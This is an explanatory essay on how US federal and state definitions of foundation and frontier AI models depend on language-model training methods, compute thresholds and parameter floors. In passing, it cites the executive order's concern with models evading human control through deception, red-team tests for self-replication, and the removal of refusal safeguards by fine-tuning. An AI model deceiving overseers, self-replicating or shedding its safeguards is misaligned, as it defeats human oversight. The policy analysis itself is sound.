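# What US definitions of foundation and frontier AI models assume about training

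## How language models are trained and what a foundation model is

Since 2023 the US federal government and several states have written rules for the most capable artificial intelligence models, the large general-purpose systems that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta build. The rules address matters such as safety testing, incident reports and model security, but each must first define which models it covers. Capability is hard to measure, especially before a model exists, so drafters have relied on descriptions of how developers make the models, such as the data they use, the size of the model and the amount of computing used in training. These descriptions fit well with the basic method behind nearly every leading system of the early 2020s, but people disagree about how well they would fit a powerful system built in another way.

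### The language-model recipe

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Developers build it in phases. According to the university textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), people in the field call a particular sequence of phases a "recipe". The first and usually largest phase is pretraining.

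Pretraining starts with a very large collection of text. For Llama 3, a family of models that Meta released in 2024, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) reports a collection of about 15 trillion tokens, much of it from the web. Meta's team removed duplicates and low-quality pages and chose a mix of roughly 50% general knowledge, roughly 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% computer code and 8% text in other languages. Legal phrases such as "broad data" refer to collections like this.

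The model then works through the text, guessing each token from the ones before it. In symbols, training tries to make this sum as large as possible:

L = Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁ ; Θ)

Here uᵢ is the token at position i, k is the number of earlier tokens the model receives, and Θ stands for the model's parameters. A correct token that the model gave a probability of one half adds −0.69 to the sum, and one it gave a probability of one in a hundred adds −4.6. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have raised the sum. The program supplies the true token before each new prediction, whatever the model predicted, so mistakes do not carry over into later predictions.

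A parameter, or weight, is one of the numbers inside the model that this process adjusts. Together, the parameters determine how the model turns an input into an output. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion parameters, and the largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion. Van Duijn and colleagues give the current range as millions to over a trillion.

Nobody has to label the text with correct answers, because the next word is the answer. This is called self-supervision. Networks used to be trained mainly on examples that people had labelled, such as photographs tagged with the objects in them, and the cost of labelling limited how far this method could be taken. Training a network to predict a hidden part of the data removes that limit. The hidden part need not be the next word. BERT, a Google model from 2018, learned by filling in words missing from the middle of sentences, and Meta's team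 trained a speech component for Llama 3 by masking stretches of audio. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* that self-supervision dominated the early days of deep learning, then lost ground to labelled training for about a decade before it came back.

A model fresh from pretraining can continue a text, but it is a poor assistant. It may well answer a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Developers address this in post-training. They first use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a much smaller set of examples, typically instructions paired with good responses. They then use some form of preference tuning. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and a second model is trained to predict which answer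 they would prefer. Developers then adjust the language model's parameters so that its answers score well with the second model. Direct preference optimization adjusts the language model directly on the comparisons, without a second model's scores. Meta used it for Llama 3 alongside rejection sampling, in which the language model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring model picks the best, and developers train the language model on those.

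More recent recipes add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits mathematics and programming. The model writes several attempts at a problem, and an automatic checker tests whether, for example, the code compiles or the answer is right. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. This stage has no hidden word to recover, and the reward comes from outside the data. The term "self-supervised" therefore describes only part of how a finished chatbot is trained, and that part shrinks as reinforcement learning makes up more of the training.

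A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training ends. Using the trained model is called inference, and the operations this takes are called inference compute. Models often give better answers when they work longer on a question, so two copies of the same model can perform quite differently despite identical training.

### Counting operations

The size of a training run is usually given in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. Developers can log these as they go. Outsiders generally estimate them with a short formula:

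C ≈ 6 × N × D

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the formula C ≈ 6ND, where C is the total number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. To predict one token, the network multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter, or 2N. It then runs backwards to calculate how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about twice as many operations, or 4N. The total is about 6N operations per token, or 6ND over D tokens.

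Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text, roughly the middle member of the Llama 3 family, takes about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a sixteenth of the usual threshold in US rules, 10²⁶. A model trained on the same amount of text would need around 1.1 trillion parameters to cross the threshold. For the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is still well short of the threshold. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports the same figure.

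The formula is still an approximation, made for a particular kind of network. Kaplan and colleagues left out a term that grows with the length of the passage the model reads at once. That was reasonable for their passages of 1,024 tokens but is less so for the 128,000 that Llama 3 can handle after its later training stages. The formula also needs care with mixture-of-experts models, in which a small routing component sends each token to a few of many sub-networks and the rest are not used. For these models, *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, counts only the parameters active for a given token as N. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active at a time, would take about 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 15 trillion tokens. That is fewer than the 70-billion-parameter model above, though the model has about fourteen times as many parameters, so a rule that counts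 parameters would rank the two models in the opposite order from a rule that counts operations.

None of this is written into the law. Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the federal order that first used the 10²⁶ figure, refers to "integer or floating-point operations". The official text in the Federal Register defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers (the computer's usual way of storing decimals). California's SB 53 uses the same unit. Leaving aside the separate argument over which operations to count, a developer with a very different learning program could still add up its operations, but not by multiplying parameters by tokens.

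### Architecture is a different thing from the recipe

Architecture means the design of the network. Almost all large language models use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. At each position in a text, a transformer calculates how relevant the other tokens available to it are and draws more information from the more relevant ones. During training it can do this for every position in a passage at once, which suits the chips that AI companies use. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the transformer, better hardware and more data were the three ingredients that made very large models possible.

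Next-token training does not require a transformer, though. Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, on the same task for comparison. Transformers, in turn, have been used on data very different from ordinary text, including protein sequences and organic molecules. The details of a transformer's design also seem to matter less than one might guess. When Kaplan and colleagues made their networks deeper or wider but held the number of parameters fixed, performance barely changed, whereas adding parameters, data and computing improved it steadily. Meta's team likewise kept close to the architecture of earlier Llama models and credited the gains to better data and a bigger training run. Someone describing the leading models in 2023 therefore had decent technical reasons to write about data and scale rather than architecture.

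Neither of the two most influential US definitions, those in Executive Order 14110 and California's SB 53, names the transformer or any other architecture. The order defines a "dual-use foundation model", and its broader term "AI model" covers anything that uses "computational, statistical, or machine-learning techniques". It mentions large language models in a provision on cyber defence, but only as an example of a tool that agencies might try. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the SB 53 definitions in full. Both texts mention parts of the training process, however. The order refers to self-supervision, and SB 53 lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning among the work whose computing counts towards its threshold. Neither definition would need rewording if developers replaced the transformer with another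 network and trained it in the usual way, but it is harder to say whether that would hold if the training method changed.

### Where "foundation model" and "frontier" come from

This way of training models entered the law through academic vocabulary. Bommasani and colleagues, a group of more than a hundred researchers convened at Stanford University, introduced the term "foundation model" in August 2021. They meant any model trained on broad data, "generally using self-supervision at scale", that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. They rejected "language model" as too narrow, since some of their examples handled images. They also rejected "self-supervised model", because it named the technique rather than the change they wanted to describe, in which people build many specific products on one unfinished general model. Their definition mentions self-supervision in parentheses, qualified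 by "generally", as a description of common practice.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) quotes the Stanford definition twice, once with the phrase about self-supervision and once without it. Each version resembles a legal definition that may derive from it. The executive order's definition includes self-supervision, and SB 53's does not. The order also requires at least tens of billions of parameters. The NTIA, the federal agency that advises the president on telecommunications, acknowledges in its *Glossary* that the AI community uses "foundation model" without any such minimum. BERT, one of the original Stanford examples, has only about a third of a billion parameters.

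The term "frontier" entered the regulatory debate largely through a paper by Anderljung and colleagues, who came from AI companies, universities and think tanks. They used "frontier AI" for highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They admitted that this was too vague for a statute, and much of what legislators later did resembles their attempt to sharpen it in an appendix. Because they wanted rules to apply during development, they thought developers should be able to tell before training whether a planned model was covered. They therefore leaned towards criteria based on inputs (data, algorithms, computing power) rather than test results, which are available only once the model exists.

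They had trouble with both halves of the definition. They proposed that "broad" data should cover many economically or strategically useful tasks, so that a general crawl of the web would qualify and a set of weather records would not. They doubted that this was precise enough, and suggested that a regulator might instead publish a list of architectures, such as transformer-based language models. Neither the executive order nor SB 53 includes such a list. They proposed identifying dangerous capability indirectly, by whether a training run used more than some amount of computing, "for example" 10²⁶ operations. The executive order used the same number three months later.

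Anderljung and colleagues liked the compute threshold because it is simple and objective, and because anyone who can afford such a run can probably afford to comply. They also recognized that better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations, so models below the threshold become more capable every year. They suggested a threshold that would fall over time by formula. They listed assumptions that deserved more scrutiny, including the assumption that advanced models would continue to need very large resources. They defined "frontier" models by their danger, and used computing power to guess in advance which models would be dangerous. Under SB 53, by contrast, a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier model regardless of its capabilities.

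Executive Order 14110 dates from 30 October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). A further order told officials to review everything that agencies had done under the rescinded one (Federal Register, 2025). In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 but signed its successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The newest federal instrument is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. According to TechTarget, developers may choose to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before its wider release.

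## The definition in Executive Order 14110

The Biden Administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) identifies powerful models in two ways. Section 3(k) describes a "dual-use foundation model" in words, and section 4.2(b) sets numerical thresholds. The two cover slightly different sets of models, and the order is unclear about which one determines whether a company has to report to the government.

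### The five elements of section 3(k)

Section 3(k) defines a dual-use foundation model as an AI model with five features. The definition joins them with "and", so a model must have all five.

| Element | What it describes | When a developer can check it |
|---|---|---|
| "trained on broad data" | the training data | before training |
| "generally uses self-supervision" | the training method | before training |
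| "at least tens of billions of parameters" | the size of the model | before training |
| "applicable across a wide range of contexts" | the uses of the model | partly before, mostly after |
| high performance at seriously risky tasks, or easy modification to reach it | dangerous capability | after training, by testing |

Section 3 has 33 entries, including "watermarking" and "floating-point operation", but none for "broad data", "self-supervision" or "parameter".

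The self-supervision element is the oddest of the five, because self-supervision is something developers use during training, not something a finished model uses. "Generally" could mean that self-supervision did most of the training, or that models of this kind usually involve it. The 2021 Stanford definition mentioned self-supervision only in passing, but the order includes it in a list of conditions, so it looks like a requirement, though a soft one. A developer who never used self-supervision could argue that the model falls outside the definition, and an official could reply that "generally" allows exceptions. No agency or court appears to have settled the question.

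The fifth element concerns tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety. Three examples follow:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities across many kinds of target;
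- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

The definition introduces the list with "such as", so other similarly serious dangers would also count. In July 2024 NTIA, the telecommunications agency, called the third danger "as-yet speculative" because the AI agents of the time could not reliably carry out complex or open-ended tasks. It added that open models complicate this assessment, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards and give it more permissions than its developer intended.

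A model also has the fifth feature if someone could "easily" modify it to perform dangerously. The order has no measure of "easily", and a modification that takes an AI company an afternoon may be beyond a hobbyist. A model meets the definition even if its developer releases it with technical safeguards meant to keep users from the unsafe capabilities. A chatbot that refuses every question about nerve agents is therefore judged by what it could do without the refusals.

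### The reporting duties and the interim thresholds

In section 4.2(a), the Biden Administration gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information about industries important to national defence. Companies had to report if they were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "potential" dual-use foundation models. Because the order included the word "potential", the duty could begin before a model existed.

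These companies had to report their training activities and plans, including how they protected training from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model weights, how they secured the weights, and the results of red-team testing, in which testers look for flaws and harmful behaviour. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance on such testing. Until it did, a company had to include the results of any tests it had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" had to report the cluster's location and total computing power.

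Section 4.2(b) told the Secretary to define the technical conditions for models and clusters subject to these duties, and to update them regularly. Until then, the duties applied to:

- any model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations;
- any model trained primarily on biological sequence data with more than 10²³ operations;
- any cluster in a single data centre whose machines are connected at over 100 gigabits per second and have a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training.

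A cluster at the reporting threshold could complete a reportable training run in weeks. At its theoretical maximum speed, it would reach the training threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs achieve only part of that speed, and at 40% the job would take about a month.

Biological sequence data are strings of letters that stand for the building blocks of DNA, RNA or proteins. The same cluster at full speed would reach the biological threshold in under 17 minutes, so a developer could cross it with far less hardware. The order does not explain why this threshold is a thousand times lower, but the drafters evidently saw biological models as a separate problem. Section 4.4 also commissioned a study of the biosecurity risks from generative models trained on biological data. Section 3 does not define "primarily" or "biological sequence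 data".

### Whether the number was enough

A weather model trained only on weather records, using 2 × 10²⁶ operations, would probably not meet the "broad data" element, and perhaps not the fifth element either. Whether the company that trained it would still have had to report depends on how one reads sections 3(k) and 4.2 together.

There is a decent argument that the weather company did not have to report. Section 4.2(a) covers companies working on potential dual-use foundation models and describes reports about those models. If the company had none, it would have had little to report. On this view, the thresholds narrow the category, so only dual-use foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations are reportable.

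The numbers in section 4.2(b) are more naturally read as a temporary substitute for the description in section 3(k) than as an addition to it. Section 4.2(b) refers to "any model" above the number, without repeating the description. A model trained mainly on protein or DNA sequences has hardly been trained on broad data and may not be useful in a wide range of contexts, and many biological models had well under ten billion parameters. If biological models also had to satisfy section 3(k), their 10²³ threshold would have covered almost nothing, and lawyers usually avoid a reading that leaves a clause without any effect.

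Section 4.2(c), which concerns foreign customers who rent American cloud computing, is more explicit. It addresses large models with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. Until the Secretary defined this in technical terms, a model "shall be considered" to have those capabilities if it needed more than 10²⁶ operations and its developer trained it on a cluster of the size described above. The section openly uses the threshold as a proxy for capability and does not include the dual-use description. Similar wording in section 4.2(b) would have removed the doubt.

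### The parameter floor

"At least tens of billions of parameters" is a loose phrase. Read strictly, the plural suggests 20 billion or more, but NTIA took it to mean 10 billion. The formula C ≈ 6ND shows how much text a model of that size would need to reach the main compute threshold:

D = 10²⁶ / (6 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁵ tokens

That is about 110 times the text that Meta collected for Llama 3. A floor of 20 billion parameters would only halve the figure. A developer who follows the language-model recipe and reaches 10²⁶ operations will therefore have a model far above the floor, so the floor adds nothing to the compute test. The same is true of mixture-of-experts models, because the formula counts only their active parameters and their total is larger.

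In reinforcement learning, a model trains on text it generates itself. It uses about 2N operations to produce each token and another 6N to learn from it, where N is the number of parameters. At 8N per token, a model with 10 billion parameters would still need about 1.25 × 10¹⁵ tokens to reach the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. But the model would generate these tokens during training, so a shortage of existing text would no longer rule out such a run.

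A system could meet the compute test but fall below the parameter floor only if its training uses each parameter far more often than a language model's does, or if it stores what it has learned outside its parameters.

By contrast, a model with 10 billion parameters reaches the biological threshold of 10²³ operations after training on only about 1.7 trillion tokens, roughly a ninth of Llama 3's text. A 7-billion-parameter model would cross it after about 2.4 trillion tokens and still fall below the parameter floor. For biological models, it therefore mattered in practice whether "any model" included models below that floor.

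The Secretary of Commerce could revise the compute thresholds as technology changed. The parameter floor was in section 3, which gave the Secretary no such power, so changing it would have required a new order from the president.

### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. On 11 September, it proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would notify the Bureau every quarter of covered activities under way or planned for the next six months, and would have 30 days to answer the questions it sent back.

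The proposed regulation's trigger was "any AI model training run using more than 10^26 computational operations", with no mention of dual-use foundation models. But in the introduction to the rule, the Bureau wrote that the requirements were intended for dual-use foundation models that met the technical conditions. An introduction can help to interpret a regulation, but the regulation itself sets the duty, so the weather company would have had to notify the Bureau under the rule as drafted.

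The description mattered at the next stage, because the Bureau's questions had to cover the training, ownership, protection and testing of dual-use foundation models. The proposed rule repeated the five elements to define that term for companies. "Dual-use foundation model" had become a duty word, which only describes what a covered developer must do, rather than a scope word, which decides whether the law covers a model. The weather company would therefore have had to send the notification, but could then have answered that it had no such model.

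The Bureau defined a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". Its examples, unsupervised learning during pretraining and reinforcement learning from human feedback during fine-tuning, came from language-model training, but the definition expressly went beyond them. A developer using an entirely different learning method would have had trouble arguing that it did not train its model. The Bureau did not settle whether pretraining and later fine-tuning count as one run or several. A model could pass 10²⁶ operations in total without any single stage doing so.

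The Bureau's proposed definition of model weights was narrower than the one in the order. Section 3 of the order covers any numerical parameter that helps determine a model's outputs, whereas the Bureau's definition covered only parameters "used in the layers of a neural network". A system that was not a neural network could therefore have triggered the notification without having any model weights to report on.

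The Bureau also specified that one multiplication followed by one addition counts as two operations, which matches the formula used above. It raised the threshold in the cluster test to 300 gigabits per second and no longer required the machines to be in one data centre. It dropped biological models from the proposed trigger because it planned to handle them in a separate survey.

In the Federal Register notice, the Bureau estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the model or cluster thresholds, and that the lowest compute threshold in the order was above "all or virtually all models in use". With so few models above the compute threshold, there was little opportunity to see whether it and the written description would cover different models in practice.

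### How NTIA and NIST used the description

The description mattered more in documents that imposed no reporting duty, because they had no compute threshold to use instead. The order directed NTIA to study dual-use foundation models whose weights are publicly available. Its report, published on 30 July (NTIA 2024), recommended that the government monitor the risks without restricting the open models then available.

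NTIA's report left out models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Its chapter *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* lists this as a limitation. NTIA wrote that many open models below that size were highly capable, and that better architectures and training methods could let small models match larger ones.

NTIA's *Recommendations*, a later chapter, reports that Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, did better on a number of benchmarks than the older Llama 2 70B, which has 70 billion. NTIA's source was a post on a site for software developers, and general benchmarks do not measure danger. NTIA also wrote that the larger model "does meet the definition" without discussing in that passage whether it posed the serious risk that the fifth element requires. Still, the example shows that the parameter floor could exclude the more capable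 of two models that the same company made in much the same way.

NTIA gave the biological example of Evo, a model that works with DNA, RNA and proteins. Evo seemed to meet most of the definition but had about 7 billion parameters. Some other biological design tools had only hundreds of millions. Many image and video generators also needed no more than 10 billion parameters, and people could make deepfakes on a home computer.

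NTIA concluded that any numerical measure may go out of date. It suggested ten factors for future definitions, including parameters, training compute, data quality, architecture and training methods, versatility, measured capabilities and number of users. It did not say how to combine them. Even updating a threshold is awkward, according to a footnote. If the same amount of computing produces a more dangerous model each year, the threshold should fall. But if training becomes so cheap that many people can do it, a low threshold may be impossible to enforce, which is a reason to cover fewer models.

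NIST worked on the definition through the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which it housed. The institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a July 2024 draft of voluntary guidance, copied section 3(k) into its glossary. The glossary also had a separate entry for "foundation model", which included the first four elements of the section 3(k) definition but no test of danger. That entry cites the order, although the order does not define the term. The parameter floor thus spread from a definition of dangerous models to one of foundation models generally.

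The Institute listed sexual images of children and non-consensual intimate images of real people among the harms that developers should prevent. But the floor excluded many smaller, specialized models that the Institute said could cause harm, including some image generators. The guidance therefore did not cover some of the tools best suited to producing such images.

In the draft, the Institute also asked developers to estimate a planned model's dangerous capabilities by comparing it with existing models whose capabilities they had already measured. It considered the amount of data, computing and parameters a useful rough guide in some cases, but an imprecise one whose relation to any particular risk was uncertain. Despite this caution about scale, the Institute's parent department proposed a reporting rule based on a single number, though a rough guide may be good enough for deciding whom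 to ask for information.

The second draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) combined the two glossary entries into one. The combined entry has all five elements, applies "for the purposes of these guidelines only", and still excludes smaller specialized models. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the Institute had received comments from more than 70 experts on the first draft and would accept comments on the second until 15 March 2025.

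### Revocation

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, while that comment period was still open. The Commerce Department lost the instruction to collect reports and the definition its proposed rule relied on. It kept the underlying legal power, because the Defense Production Act is a statute and the Bureau had also cited an older executive order that delegates authority under the Act. Comments on the proposed rule had closed on 11 October 2024. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), based on a copy from that November, lists the rule as proposed, and the Department does not appear to have finalized it since. The current federal order, Executive Order 14409, defines the models it covers by measured cyber capability and does not describe their training.

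## The definitions in California, New York and later federal bills

State legislators took the threshold of 10²⁶ operations from Executive Order 14110, but at first they left out its description of a dual-use foundation model. California's SB 1047 defined the models it covered by the amount and cost of the computing used to train them. Its successor, SB 53, brought back a description of the model's data and range of uses, and New York and two members of Congress have since adopted the same wording. Some of these texts cover the imaginary weather model from the previous section, which was trained only on weather records with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, but others probably do not.

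### SB 1047 and the price of computing

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, used the term "covered model". In the first version, a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations could still qualify if its developer could reasonably expect it to perform about as well on common benchmarks as a model above that threshold. This would have covered models that were trained more efficiently, but developers would have had to forecast test results to know whether their models qualified. The same difficulty had led Anderljung and colleagues towards a compute threshold.

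By June the performance route had gone and the bill had a cost test. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, gives two ways to be a covered model:

- training with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, where that computing costs more than $100 million;
- fine-tuning an existing covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

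Developers were to calculate the cost using the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training. Salaries and data did not count, and a company that owned its chips would still have used the cloud price.

Since a model had to pass both the compute test and the cost test, the price of computing determined which was harder to meet. A hundred million dollars for 10²⁶ operations is one dollar per 10¹⁸. Above that price, any run that passed the compute test would also pass the cost test, but below it, a run could exceed 10²⁶ operations and still cost too little to be covered. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ in an hour. The break-even rental price is then $1.44 an hour. If the price fell to 72 cents, a developer could use up to 2 × 10²⁶ operations before the bill applied, and the weather model would be exactly at that limit.

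The effective threshold would therefore have risen as computing got cheaper, whereas Anderljung and colleagues had wanted it to fall over time. The Assembly committee noted that the legislature might have to change the figure if the cost of a 10²⁶ run dropped below $100 million and such models turned out to be dangerous.

The committee thought the bill did not yet cover any existing model. It estimated that the most advanced models of the time were trained with roughly a tenth of the threshold compute, and thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4 could cause the kind of mass-casualty harm the bill addressed. It also thought that better data and more carefully designed architectures might one day make a model trained with 10²⁵ operations dangerous, or that models trained with 10²⁶ might prove harmless.

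SB 1047 did not define covered models by their data or generality. The main part of its definition covered any "artificial intelligence model" above its compute and cost thresholds, so the weather model, or a protein model of the same size, would have been covered if computing cost more than 50 cents per 10¹⁸ operations. Yet the committee described the bill as being about risk assessments for "powerful, generally-capable models". Legislators seem to have assumed that a model this large would be general, which was a fair guess in 2024, when language models were the obvious candidates for training runs of that size. The bill also reused the order's figures for computing clusters to determine which operators had to check whether a customer planned to train a covered model.

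### The fine-tuning line

The second part of SB 1047's definition, which covered fine-tuning, mainly divided responsibility between developers. If someone fine-tuned a covered model with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the result was a "covered model derivative", and the original developer remained responsible for it. At 3 × 10²⁵ or more, the result was a new covered model, and whoever had fine-tuned it became its developer.

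The Assembly committee thought this line was much too high. According to leaked specifications, which the committee admitted might be unreliable, GPT-4 had trained on about 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI had told customers that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee converted to roughly 200,000 tokens, or about one 65-millionth of GPT-4's training text. But the bill left the original developer responsible until someone else had added nearly a third of the threshold for a whole new model. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across such a range.

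The comparison is a bit loose, because visibly changing a model's behaviour is not the same as giving it a new dangerous ability. A few hundred examples may be enough to stop a chatbot refusing requests, but teaching it biology that it never learned would take far more. Still, the committee was right that the number had no obvious connection to the risk. In August, amendments added a $10 million cost condition here too, but kept the 3 × 10²⁵ figure. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill the following month.

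### How SB 53 acquired a description

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, started much smaller. The March 2025 version dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. It already used the Stanford term in the heading of its chapter on employees, "Whistleblower Protections: Critical Risks in AI Foundation Models" (AGORA, *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)*, 2025). According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the protections applied to any "developer", defined as anyone who had trained a foundation model with computing power that cost at least $100 million, regardless of the number of operations.

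In July, Wiener turned the bill into a broader transparency law, and the threshold changed from dollars to operations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written for a hearing on 16 July, gives the new terms. A "large developer" was a person who had trained, or begun to train, at least one foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "foundation model" was an AI model that met three conditions:

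- trained on a broad data set;
- designed for generality of output;
- adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks.

The numerical threshold applied to the company, and the three-part description determined which of its models the duties covered. A company with one model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would have had to publish a transparency report for each new foundation model it released, including one trained with a thousandth as many operations. A company whose only model was that small would have had no such duty.

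The description narrowed the scope of the July bill. Large AI companies also build spam filters, systems that rank advertisements, and models for weather or chip design, and without some test of generality the bill would have covered all of these. The bill also expected developers to explain how, if at all, they excluded foundation models that posed no material catastrophic risk, so they could exclude small general models as well.

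The arrangement lasted until September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's later *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, lists the changes made to meet opponents' concerns, including the exclusion of foundation models below the compute threshold. The amended bill introduced the term "frontier model" for a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and moved nearly all the duties onto frontier models. The description of a foundation model stayed in the bill, although it had lost much of its purpose now that the threshold applied to the same model.

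The official summaries also changed. In CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a digest from the summer lists all three conditions, while the digest of the enacted law has only "a foundation model, as defined".

### Why the drafters added it

The committee analyses justify the compute threshold at some length and the description hardly at all. In its July discussion of scope, the Assembly committee compares the 10²⁶ figure with SB 1047's and with the European Union's, which is ten times lower, and considers how the number might go out of date. It then restates the three conditions in one sentence and moves on. (It also calls the threshold a number of operations per second. That would be a million of the order's reportable clusters running at full speed. The bill itself, correctly, had a total.)

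The bill's structure is probably the best explanation. In both March and July, the bill identified a company by one large model and then imposed duties concerning its other models, so it needed a term for the models those duties covered. SB 1047 did not need one because it applied the threshold to each model separately. Both years' analyses also contrast "predictive AI", such as Netflix's programme recommendations, which is trained on small, specific data sets, with systems trained on huge collections of text. The three conditions draw roughly the same line, though the committee does not give this as the reason for them.

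The wording of SB 53's definition looks European. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a negotiating draft of the EU's AI Act that defined a foundation model as one trained on broad data at scale, "designed for generality of output", and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. SB 53's definition is almost the same but omits "at scale". The EU later replaced the term with "general-purpose AI model". The July analysis lists the AI Act as one of three inspirations for the bill's scope, along with SB 1047 and the report of the expert group that Newsom convened after vetoing that bill. The group also wrote about "foundation models", which is unsurprising because Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of its report, was also the lead author of the Stanford paper that coined the term. But the final report appeared in June 2025, three months after the term was in the bill.

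Legislators may also have seen the three conditions as a description of familiar models rather than a test that would exclude some models. The Assembly committee's July analysis opens with the phrase "'Frontier' or 'foundation' models", as if the two were the same, and the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), the analysis for the final Senate vote, does the same. The enacted law distinguishes them. So does the Assembly committee later in its analysis, where it calls frontier models the most advanced foundation models and describes foundation models as tools "pre-trained on extensive datasets" that developers can fine-tune for particular tasks. This is broadly how language models are made. The committee justifies measuring computing on the grounds that progress comes mostly from scaling, so the leading models at any time are generally those that took the most computing to train.

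When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he complained that it might miss smaller, specialized models that were just as dangerous. Yet SB 53 excludes specialized models more firmly than SB 1047 did, because even a very large one can now fall outside the definition.

### What the enacted definition counts

AGORA's copy of the enacted chapter has twelve definitions, none of which explains "broad", "generality" or "distinctive". The executive order made dangerous capability part of its definition, but SB 53 addresses it through a duty on large companies whose models are already covered. They must publish how they decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

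The weather model is probably outside, since weather records are hardly a broad data set and its developer designed it to produce forecasts.

SB 53 is more precise than the earlier texts about how to count training operations. The count must include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. If a company uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, neither stage alone passes the 10²⁶ threshold, but the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model is covered. The Commerce Department's proposed rule had left open whether to add these stages together. The count also carries over between releases, so if version two is a further-trained version one, the operations used to train version one are included.

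The statute does not mention the computing that developers use for failed runs and small experiments before the main run, or for generating training text with existing models. A literal reading would exclude an abandoned run that contributed nothing to the finished model, but could either include or exclude the operations used to produce synthetic text.

Under a literal reading of California's law, a frontier model can have no frontier developer. If company A releases a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and company B trains it further with 2 × 10²⁵, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the result appears to be a frontier model. But the law places its duties on a "frontier developer", a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing to meet the threshold, and neither company has done so. California could argue that B took on A's operations along with A's model, though the wording offers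 little support for this argument.

The same condition exempts hobbyists. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded frontier model on a home computer has a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but has personally used almost none of them. SB 1047 would have kept the original developer responsible for that copy. SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's "covered model derivative" and applies its duties to the frontier developer's own models.

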